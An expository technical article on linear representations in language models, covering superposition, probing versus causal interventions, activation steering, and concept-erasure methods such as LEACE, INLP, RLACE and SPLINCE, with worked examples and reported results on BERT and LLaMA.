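# Linear representations and sparse autoencoders: finding, erasing and steering causal features in language models

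## How language models store information as directions, and when a direction counts as causal

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, one for each piece of text at each stage of the calculation. Training determines what the numbers represent. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as its language, its sentiment or the sex of the person it describes, each correspond to how far the point lies along a particular direction.

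Someone who knows the direction for a property can read that property off the activation, and may be able to change the model's output by moving the activation along the direction. But being able to read a property this way does not guarantee that moving the activation will change the output. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now tests whether the model's computation depends on a direction that researchers can read.

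### One prompt through the model

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave the prompt "Long live the" to LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000. It has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and this vector starts a running total at the token's position, called the residual stream.

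The stream then passes through 32 layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "the" can come to carry something about "Long live". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out (leaving aside some rescaling steps):

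h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention but before its MLP. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers add. This is convenient for experimenters because adding another vector, for example at layer 15, is the same kind of operation the layers perform, and every later layer processes the result.

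After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position, λ, with an output vector γ(y) for each word y in the vocabulary. This dot product, λ·γ(y), multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. It is called the logit of y, and the probability of y is proportional to the exponential of its logit. For "Long live the", the four most probable next words are "king", "King", "Queen" and "queen".

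### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors from 2013, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". That regularity was patchier than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The current form of the claim owes most to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*: networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. As a formula,

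h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of one concept and each α is how strongly that concept is present.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models store all concepts as directions, is almost certainly false, since days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, that models store some concepts this way, can't be refuted, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that it was not one of the "some". They want every claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature mattered, for example, in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its activations distinguished black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's 99% of the time. The network did encode the board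 linearly, but by player and opponent rather than by colour, which researchers had tried first.

Park and colleagues separate three senses of "linear representation". The first is about paired words, where the output vectors of "queen" and "king" differ in the same direction as those of "woman" and "man". The second is measurement, where a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can read the concept. The third is intervention, where adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

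For the final layer, a few lines of algebra connect word-pair differences, measuring a concept and steering it. Because logits are dot products, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all male–female word pairs differ along one direction g, the log-odds equal a(λ·g), where a is a positive number that depends on the pair, and the same weighted sum λ·g measures the concept in any context. Adding c times a vector u to λ raises the log-odds by ca(u·g). For another concept, with direction g′, the log-odds shift by an amount proportional to u·g′. A clean steering vector therefore needs a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of sex, such as French versus English.

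So the best direction for reading a concept and the best direction for editing it may be different vectors. Park and colleagues convert the reading direction g into the editing direction by multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary's output vectors. This assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated among words picked at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a word is French should do little to help predict whether it refers to a man.

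"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts. For each one, it checked how well each word pair lined up with the average direction of the other pairs, compared with 100,000 random word pairs. All the concepts passed except the relation of a thing to its part. The French–Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male–female direction did not. Adding 0.1 times the male–female vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "Queen" the top word. At 0.2 the top word was "queen", and by 0.4 "king" had left the top five.

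The algebra covers only the final layer, but most steering happens in middle layers, with many nonlinear steps still to come. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments keep finding that linear reading and editing work best in the middle layers, which the theory doesn't cover, and nobody has a settled explanation. The reliance on word pairs is also a restriction. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) observes that *truthfulness* has no pair of words to subtract.

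### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models do this by using nearly perpendicular directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

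Features in the pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, its two neighbours each appear to be on at 0.31 and the two far features at −0.81. The network can filter out these errors with a threshold. But if two features that are not neighbours are both fully on, their sum points exactly along the direction between them. The network then registers the absent feature between them at 0.62 and the two present features at only 0.19 each. Superposition is worthwhile only if such coincidences are rare, so it needs sparse features, meaning ones that are absent from most inputs.

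A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation inside an MLP. If there are more concept directions than coordinates, each coordinate must take part in many of them, so the neuron will respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. This is why researchers are interested in directions rather than neurons, and in sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to split an activation into a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions.

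It is less certain how far this hypothesis holds in large models. Neurons that mix several features are consistent with it but don't prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which such neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. If the hypothesis does hold, an edit along one direction also affects any direction that overlaps with it. For example, if two directions overlap by 0.31, moving an activation one unit along the first also changes the reading of the second by 0.31.

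### Readable information and used information

Suppose a toy model must choose between "are" and "is", and its activation has two entries, (s, r). The entry s is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The entry r is +1 for formal text and −1 for casual text, and is left over from some earlier step. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 3s. A probe on r can distinguish formal from casual text with perfect accuracy, but setting r to zero doesn't change the logit difference for any sentence, because that difference depends only on s.

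Edits can also mislead. If every formal sentence in the researcher's sample happens to have a plural subject and every casual one a singular subject, then s + r separates formal from casual text perfectly, and a probe may learn the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction from the activation (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and the preference for "are" drops from 3 to 0. The preference drops because the edit deleted the subject's number, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that formality drives the verb. It is just as easy to miss information that the model does use. If the model has two copies of s and its rule needs only one, deleting either copy alone leaves the output unchanged.

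Real networks behave in all these ways, and probe accuracy alone would not distinguish them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which Ravichander and others trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still detect the property. Elazar and others removed parts of speech and grammatical relations from a model's activations, and found that removing a property that a probe could read well did not necessarily do much damage to word prediction. By contrast, Giulianelli and others used a probe for singular and plural to adjust activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects.

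### Ways of editing an activation

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the model runs. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) has a compact notation that covers most of the single-direction kinds. Let v be a direction of length 1 and b a constant background vector. The strength of the concept is a = (h − b)·v, and the edit

h′ = h + (a′ − a)v

sets it to a chosen value a′ without touching anything perpendicular to v.

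Ablation sets a′ to zero, or to its average over many texts. It tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, subject to the caveat about spare copies. Swapping sets a′ to the value measured on a different prompt. Researchers also swap whole activations, which is called activation patching. In the toy model, putting the s from a singular sentence into a plural one changes the preference from 3 to −3, which is good evidence that s carries what the verb depends on. Steering adds a fixed amount c, so that h′ = h + cv. It is the most popular of the three methods but probably gives the weakest evidence about what the model normally uses. A large enough shift can move the activation to a value it never takes on ordinary text, and that alone may change the output.

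Several well-known methods for finding and editing directions date from 2023, and their short citations are ambiguous. "Belrose et al. (2023)" can refer to the paper on LEACE, which erases concepts, or the one on the tuned lens, which decodes predictions from middle layers. "Hernandez et al. (2023)" can refer to the paper on REMEDI, which writes facts into activations, or the one on linear relational embeddings, which model relations such as country to capital.

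### Four questions

A probe tests whether a concept can be read from a model's activations, but its accuracy means little by itself because a flexible enough classifier can memorise its examples. Belinkov describes Hewitt and Liang's solution, which is to also train the same probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy. Linear probes tend to show a large difference. More complex probes often score high on both tasks, so their accuracy may reflect the probe's ability to memorise more than what the model represents.

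Changing a causal direction should alter the output more than a random control does, since any large disturbance will have some effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable control for every edit, a random vector of the same length, applied at the same layers and with the same multiplier. In all four models, the random vectors had a much smaller effect.

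*Is the change confined to its target?* The same paper also applied each edit to a question about a third concept, one the model had been answering correctly, and counted how often the answer went wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, another Meta model, the results were:

| Source of the direction | Intended effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
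| Averages of inputs | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Averaging has the smallest side effects, but it also has a smaller intended effect than the paper's own method. Per unit of intended effect, the two methods have about the same side effects (0.38 in both cases). A side-effect figure is therefore hard to interpret without the intended effect next to it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. This is a stricter test than making a successful edit. A researcher who tries every layer and twenty strengths, then reports the best combination, has found an edit that works but has not shown that anyone knew beforehand what it would do.

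The "Long live the" example does fairly well on all four criteria. The male–female concept is readable in that its word pairs line up far better than random pairs. The edit raised "queen" over "king" and a French–Spanish vector did not, although this compares it with another concept rather than with random directions. The edit correctly left the choice between "King" and "king" unchanged, but at higher strengths "lady" and "woman" entered the top five, so it promoted female words in general, not just "queen" over "king". Park and colleagues had derived the direction of the change in advance, which was possible largely because only a dot product separates the final activation from the logits, whereas there is no such formula for an edit at layer 15.

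## The LEACE theorem: removing every linear trace of a concept

Ablating one direction defeats the probe that reads along it, but a second probe, trained on the edited activations, can often find the same concept along another direction. Concept erasure tries to defeat all such probes at once. In *LEACE* (short for least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the exact condition under which an edit defeats every linear probe, and the smallest edit that meets it. This edit can be computed with a formula from averages and covariances alone, without training a classifier.

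### What counts as erased

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gave an early definition of guardedness. A set of activations is guarded for a concept against a family of classifiers if none of them predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common class.

Belrose and colleagues replaced accuracy with loss, the penalty minimised in training. Let x be the activation and z its label, a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Then x guards z if the lowest average loss any predictor in the family can reach on x is as high as it could be for any random vector. A constant vector carries no information about z, so this means that no predictor in the family beats the best constant guess. For linear guardedness, the predictors have the form Ax + b and the losses are convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than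 the average of their two losses. The usual losses for training linear probes, such as cross-entropy and squared error, are convex.

Accuracy is not convex, so the two definitions can disagree. Suppose the activation is a single number. In class A it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, and class B has the signs reversed. Both classes average zero, so the theorem below implies that logistic regression will learn a weight of zero. Yet the rule "negative means A" is right two thirds of the time. The theorem therefore covers probes trained in the usual way, but not every threshold someone might choose by hand.

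### Equal averages, zero covariance and failed probes

The central result is that three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average activation is the same in every class.
- Every entry of x has zero covariance with every entry of z.

Write p_j for the share of examples in class j, μ_j for the average activation in that class, and μ for the overall average. The link between averages and covariance takes one line:

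Cov(x, z_j) = E[x z_j] − E[x]E[z_j] = p_j(μ_j − μ)

Every class has some examples, so p_j is positive and the covariance is zero exactly when μ_j = μ.

Now suppose the class averages are equal, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality extends the definition of convexity from two points to any average. It guarantees that the average loss over class j is at least the loss at the class's average prediction:

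E[L(Ax + b, j) | class j] ≥ L(Aμ_j + b, j) = L(Aμ + b, j)

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores x and outputs the same constant, Aμ + b, for every class. The linear predictor therefore does no better overall than this constant, and so no better than the best constant.

For the converse, suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant. This must hold for cross-entropy in particular, where the best constant gives each class the probability p_j. If that is the minimum, the slope of the average loss with respect to every weight must be zero. The slope with respect to the logit of class j is the predicted probability minus z_j, and the logit responds to its weights in proportion to x, so

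slope = E[(p_j − z_j)x] = p_j(μ − μ_j) = −Cov(x, z_j)

A zero slope forces μ_j = μ, which is the last implication needed to show that the conditions are equivalent. The slope also gives an intuition for the theorem. A logistic probe that starts from the best constant guess takes its first training step along the covariance between activation and label, so if that covariance is zero, the probe stays at the constant guess.

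Belrose and colleagues prove a further equivalent condition, that every linear function of the activation has the same average in every class. Erasing one concept can therefore damage linear readouts of concepts correlated with it. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, then after gender is erased, a linear readout of "nurse" must have the same average for women as for men, so it can't be accurate. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure this kind of damage. They erase one concept with LEACE and record what fraction of its advantage over constant guessing a probe for another concept loses.

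### The smallest edit

An affine edit replaces x with Px + c. Adding a constant doesn't affect covariance, so

Cov(Px + c, z) = PΣ_xz

where Σ_xz is the matrix with columns p_j(μ_j − μ). The edited activation is linearly guarded exactly when PΣ_xz = 0, that is, when P sends each of those columns to zero. The columns add up to zero, so a concept with k classes takes up at most k − 1 directions. A concept with two classes takes up one, the difference between the class averages.

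Many matrices meet this condition, including P = 0, which deletes everything. LEACE chooses the P and c that minimise the mean squared change, E‖Px + c − x‖². Correlations between the entries of x complicate this, because some of what the edit deletes from one entry may be recoverable from the others.

Whitening removes the correlations. Let W be the inverse square root of Σ_xx, the covariance matrix of the activation. (If some directions never vary, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) The entries of u = W(x − μ) are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In these coordinates, the directions that covary with the label are the columns of WΣ_xz. We then rotate the axes so that the first few span those columns, and the edited activation may use only the remaining axes.

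Each entry of x − μ is a weighted sum of the entries of u, and each entry of the edited activation will be another weighted sum of them. Because the entries of u are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared difference between the two sums is simply the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The constraint sets the weights on the forbidden axes to zero. The best choice for every other weight is to leave it alone. In the original coordinates this gives

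r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with the label, converts that part back and subtracts it. Each entry of x gets its own best answer independently of the rest, so the same edit is optimal whichever weighted version of squared distance one prefers.

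With two classes whose averages differ by δ, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ_xx⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ_xx⁻¹δ]

LEACE moves each activation along δ, but the distance depends on the activation's position along a different direction, Σ_xx⁻¹δ, the direction a least-squares probe would learn. Park and colleagues' final-layer algebra similarly uses one direction to read a concept and another to edit it.

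### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, two equally likely classes have averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the total covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The class averages differ only in x₁, so the obvious edit is the orthogonal projection, which sets x₁ to zero and leaves x₂ unchanged. Its mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 2.

That edit removes more than necessary. The entry x₂ has the same average in both classes, so it gives a linear probe no information about the class. But x₂ is correlated with x₁, and the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2. LEACE replaces x₁ with this prediction, mapping (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). The change is now x₁ − x₂/2, with a mean square of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

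The activation (2, 1) illustrates the three steps. Whitening maps it to about (1.37, 0.37) and maps the class direction (1, 0) to about (0.79, −0.21). Removing the component along the whitened class direction leaves about (0.18, 0.68). Undoing the whitening gives (0.5, 1), as the formula predicts.

The edit moves every activation horizontally onto the line x₁ = x₂/2. Since the movement is not at right angles to the line, the projection is oblique. Earlier work had used orthogonal projections because they take each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But guardedness fixes only the direction that the edit must destroy. The subspace where the activations land can be chosen freely, and a slanted one can be closer on average. In Belrose and colleagues' own example, x₁ and the label are independent coin flips worth ±1, and x₂ is their sum. The oblique projection halves the mean squared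 distance that the activations move in this example, from 2 to 1.

Oblique projections can lengthen an activation. In the example above, (0, 4) becomes (2, 4). Belrose and colleagues found that at certain layers of some models the activations grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by blending LEACE's matrix with that of an orthogonal projection. The blend still guards the concept, because if two matrices send the covariance directions to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

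The formula needs labels only for fitting and can then edit unlabelled activations. A researcher who knows every label at the time of the edit can instead subtract each class's average and add back the overall average. This changes the activations less, by 1 instead of 1.5 in the example. Neither version specifically protects information that a particular task needs, which later variants such as SPLINCE aim to do.

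### What INLP, RLACE and SAL guarantee

*Null It Out* presents iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The method trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects the activations so that this classifier can no longer detect it, and repeats with a new classifier until none beats guessing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proved that the successive classifiers are orthogonal and that the combined edit is a projection. Until the loop ends, only the classifiers already trained are certain to fail. INLP may also remove far more than necessary.

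*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) showed why. With squared-error loss, INLP removes the direction that the best probe uses, Σ_xx⁻¹δ, when it needs to remove δ. In the worked example, the first probe's direction is (2, −1). Removing it leaves class averages of (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so a second probe can still tell the classes apart, and the second round removes the only remaining direction. Every activation ends up at (0, 0), although removing δ alone would have been enough.

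Their alternative, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), is a game in which one player chooses an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions and the other chooses the linear predictor that does best on what is left. The game has an exact solution for squared-error regression, which is to remove the covariance direction. It has none for classification, where the search is hard because the average of two projection matrices is generally not a projection matrix. RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set that includes those averages, alternating gradient steps between the two players. This tends to work well, but there is no proof that it finds the best projection, and the user has to choose k.

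*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses a singular value decomposition of Σ_xz to rank directions of activation space by how strongly they covary with the label, then projects out the top k. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simpler edit for two classes, a single orthogonal projection along the difference of the class averages. On word vectors, this projection matched the linear guarding that an INLP experiment had achieved in 35 rounds, and it disturbed the rest of the space less. Belrose and colleagues' theorem later explained why both methods work. SAL guarantees linear guardedness if k equals the rank of Σ_xz, and with a binary label it is the same edit as the single projection.

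| Method | What it guarantees | Result in the example | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, squared error | Classifiers trained so far fail; may remove too much | (0, 0) | 4 |
| RLACE, regression version | Best orthogonal projection; no such proof for classification | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| SAL, full rank | Linear guardedness | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| LEACE | Linear guardedness with the smallest change of any affine edit | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 |

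The guarantees hold for the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues point out that a set of biographies can be guarded for gender overall while a probe trained only on nurses' biographies still predicts gender, because the average representations of each gender may differ within that group. On new text, the class averages will match only to the extent that the sample used for fitting represents that text.

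### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the label is the sign of x₁x₂. The positive class contains the first two points and the negative class the other two. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the activation is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the two entries still recovers the label perfectly.

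A network with two hidden units can recover the label by computing |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for the positive class and 0 for the negative one. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of points to show that even a stack of ordinary linear classifiers can undo linear erasure. A four-class softmax classifier identifies the quadrant a point is in, and a second classifier predicts the label from the quadrant. The paper also shows that little information leaks this way when the concept and the intermediate prediction are both binary, which earlier work had assumed was also true with more classes.

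Real vectors can behave in the same way. After 35 rounds of INLP on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In a language model, the layers after an edit contain MLPs, which are also nonlinear, so linear guardedness at layer 15 does not prove that layer 16 can't use the concept. Belrose and colleagues justify linear erasure partly by citing evidence that networks mostly encode features in linear subspaces, and they also propose repeating the erasure at every layer.

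Linear erasure can be extended by adding nonlinear features to the activation and then erasing linearly in the larger space. Shao and colleagues did this with a version of SAL, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) did it with a version of RLACE. Both used kernels, functions that supply many nonlinear features without computing each one. But if we extend the activation in the four-point example to (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), linear erasure sets the third entry to zero, and a classifier can still multiply the first two. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that the kernel methods stop only classifiers that are linear in the chosen feature space. Its method searches for an edit after which no function from a very rich family correlates with the label. This problem has no closed-form solution,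 so the method solves it approximately, in repeated steps.

Nonlinear methods can also leave a linear trace. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection to make the class distributions match. Because the match is approximate, the class averages may still differ slightly, so they combine the projection with a linear erasure stage.

### Can erasure be perfect?

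Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, no tractable method can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the activations is known in detail. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, an activation could carry the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method without the key could not identify what to delete. Nobody has shown that trained language models store concepts in a similar way.

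*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited activation x′ and the label z, so that no classifier can do better than chance. It shows that x′ can then retain at most H(x | z) bits of information about the original activation x, where H(x | z) is the uncertainty about x that remains once the label is known. This bound holds because x′ depends only on x, so its information about x is its information about the label, which is zero, plus its information about x given the label, which can't exceed H(x | z).

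The four-point example reaches this limit. The activation carries 2 bits, and the label accounts for one of them. Keeping x₁ and deleting x₂ leaves 1 bit that is independent of the label, and anyone who knows both x₁ and the label can work out x₂. Perfect erasure is easy here for someone who knows how the label was made, even though LEACE removes nothing. Their bounds also imply that an edit that keeps u bits about the original must leak at least u − H(x | z) bits about the concept. LEACE keeps both bits here, so it leaks one.

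Chowdhury and colleagues construct edits that reach the limit under strict conditions. There must be finitely many possible activations, no activation may occur in two classes, and the probabilities in one class must be a rearrangement of those in another. The edit pairs equally likely activations across classes and merges each pair. If one class splits 50–50 between two activations and another splits 90–10, no such pairing exists, and perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information.

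*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the idea to continuous activations. Each class gets its own invertible map onto one shared distribution, so choosing the right map requires knowing the activation's class. If only the activation is available, this takes a perfect classifier for the concept being erased, much as Belrose and colleagues suspected. Saillenfest assumes such a classifier, but also assumes that every class can produce any activation, which makes some classification errors unavoidable. The exact result is therefore an idealisation, and Saillenfest shows that misclassified activations keep the class distributions from converging fully.

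*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) avoids the need for a classifier by training an encoder to produce x′ and a decoder to rebuild x from x′ and the label. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and x′ is independent of the label, then no classifier can recover the concept from x′, and no other edit that is independent of the concept keeps more information about x. The proof assumes that the activation combines the concept with some other content, that the two can be told apart, and that they are statistically independent. Real data often violate the last assumption. If 90% of nurses in a dataset are women, any activation that still identifies nurses also carries information about gender, so no method can fully preserve who is a nurse while erasing gender. In a simulation, small departures from independence caused only small damage. But the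 theorem describes an encoder that meets its conditions exactly, and training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to find one, so the conjecture remains open.

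## Erasing gender and part of speech from real models

The LEACE theorem guarantees that linear probes will fail on an edited activation, but it doesn't cover how a classifier or the rest of a language model will behave when it receives that activation. *LEACE* tests this in three experiments, one erasing gender and two erasing part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb, a determiner and so on).

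### Gender in biographies

The first experiment used short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender, recorded as female or male. Belrose and colleagues ran each biography through BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and took the last-layer activation at a special token that stands for the whole text. They then fitted LEACE to remove gender from these activations. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. RLACE came close with a similarly small edit, but INLP did not.

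Logistic regression predicted profession with 79.3% accuracy from the original vectors and 77.3% from the edited ones. The true-positive-rate gap measures the classifier's bias. For nurses, it is the share of female nurses whom the classifier identifies as nurses, minus the same share for male nurses. The root mean square of the gap across all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit. The correlation between a profession's gap and its proportion of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

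These figures seem to come from a classifier trained on the original vectors and applied to the edited ones, because Belrose and colleagues contrast them with results from a refitted classifier. When they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose to 0.158, which reversed about two thirds of the reduction in bias. The edited vectors were the same in both cases, so this difference could not have been detected with a gender probe on them. People who use published edited vectors are likely to train their own classifiers, so 0.158 is the more relevant number.

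### What remains within a profession

LEACE makes the average vector of all women equal to that of all men, whereas the true-positive-rate gap compares women and men in the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two kinds of equality conflict whenever the erased attribute is associated with the task.

Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 60% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Within each gender, a linear "nurse" score averages one point higher for nurses than for surgeons. If female surgeons average f and male surgeons average m, then all women average f + 0.6 and all men average m + 0.2. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so f = m − 0.4. Within each profession, women must therefore score 0.4 points lower than men on average. Guardedness rules out a score that depends only on profession,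 because that score would be higher on average for women.

He et al. use the term *conditional leakage* for information about the attribute that remains among examples with the same task label. They measured it in embeddings (vectors from a trained model) of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

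The table gives their results as AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. For tube detection, the classifier had access to the diagnosis, and they compared only images with the same diagnosis.

| Classifier | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
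| Tube, linear or small neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem requires, so an audit that relied on this score alone would have missed all of this leakage. The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), removes the covariance between activation and attribute within each task class, which takes up to two directions when both labels are binary. It left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE but harmed the diagnosis much less. However, it does not provide guardedness over the whole dataset, so a classifier can still infer a tube from signs of a collapsed lung.

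The theorem accounts for only part of the leakage in the table. When He and colleagues fitted and tested LEACE on the same images, which removes most of the estimation error, a linear classifier reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. TC-LEACE reduced these to 0.502 and 0.483. Much of the 0.771 comes from nonlinear classifiers, which neither method is designed to stop. The conflict also matters less when the association is weak. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of which were weakly associated pairs, TC-LEACE's average advantage for the task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These results come from image models, but the same algebra applies to vectors from BERT.

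### Protecting the task with SPLINCE

Another approach is to keep global guardedness and explicitly protect the information a task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with SPLINCE. If z is the concept and y the task label, the edit's matrix P must satisfy

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

SPLINCE is the smallest edit that meets two conditions. It removes all covariance between the activation and the concept label, as LEACE does, and it leaves every covariance between the activation and the task label unchanged. For a binary concept and task, this edit exists unless the activation's covariance vectors with the two labels lie along the same line.

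In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). If a task label has a covariance of 0.2 with each entry, LEACE reduces the first covariance to 0.1 and leaves the second at 0.2. SPLINCE instead maps the activation to (x₂, x₂), which keeps both covariances at 0.2 but raises the mean squared change from 1.5 to 2.

Both edits retain only x₂. A new linear classifier can put any weight on x₂, so it can make the same predictions from either version. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two erasers delete the same directions, linear models refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) give identical predictions. SPLINCE therefore offers such a classifier no advantage over LEACE, and it can't avoid conditional leakage either. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that the two methods differed by at most 0.009 for refitted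 linear classifiers.

Pont and Garth found much the same with BERT vectors of biographies. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy for the combination of profession and gender the classifier handles worst, was 78.8% before erasure, 59.5% after LEACE and 59.0% after SPLINCE. This drop is far larger than the two-point drop in overall accuracy in the original experiment, although the set-ups differ. Pont and Garth reached 81.6% by training a transformation of the vectors to reduce the overlap between gender and profession, then applying LEACE. This gives a better classifier, but we learn little from it about how BERT itself used gender, because the transformation reorganises BERT's vectors before the test.

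SPLINCE should be more useful when the component that uses the activation stays fixed, as the later layers of a language model do. Holstege and colleagues report that it did better than earlier methods on Winobias, a test of whether models interpret pronouns according to gender stereotypes about jobs.

### Part of speech, one layer at a time

In the second experiment, Belrose and colleagues tested BERT itself by repeating amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues' method of removing a property and checking word prediction. They erased information about 18 coarse parts of speech at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured the accuracy and loss of the predictions.

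Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17, the most that erasing 18 classes can require. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. LEACE's layer results are more credible, since deleting nearly half the dimensions would probably damage the predictions whatever those dimensions encoded.

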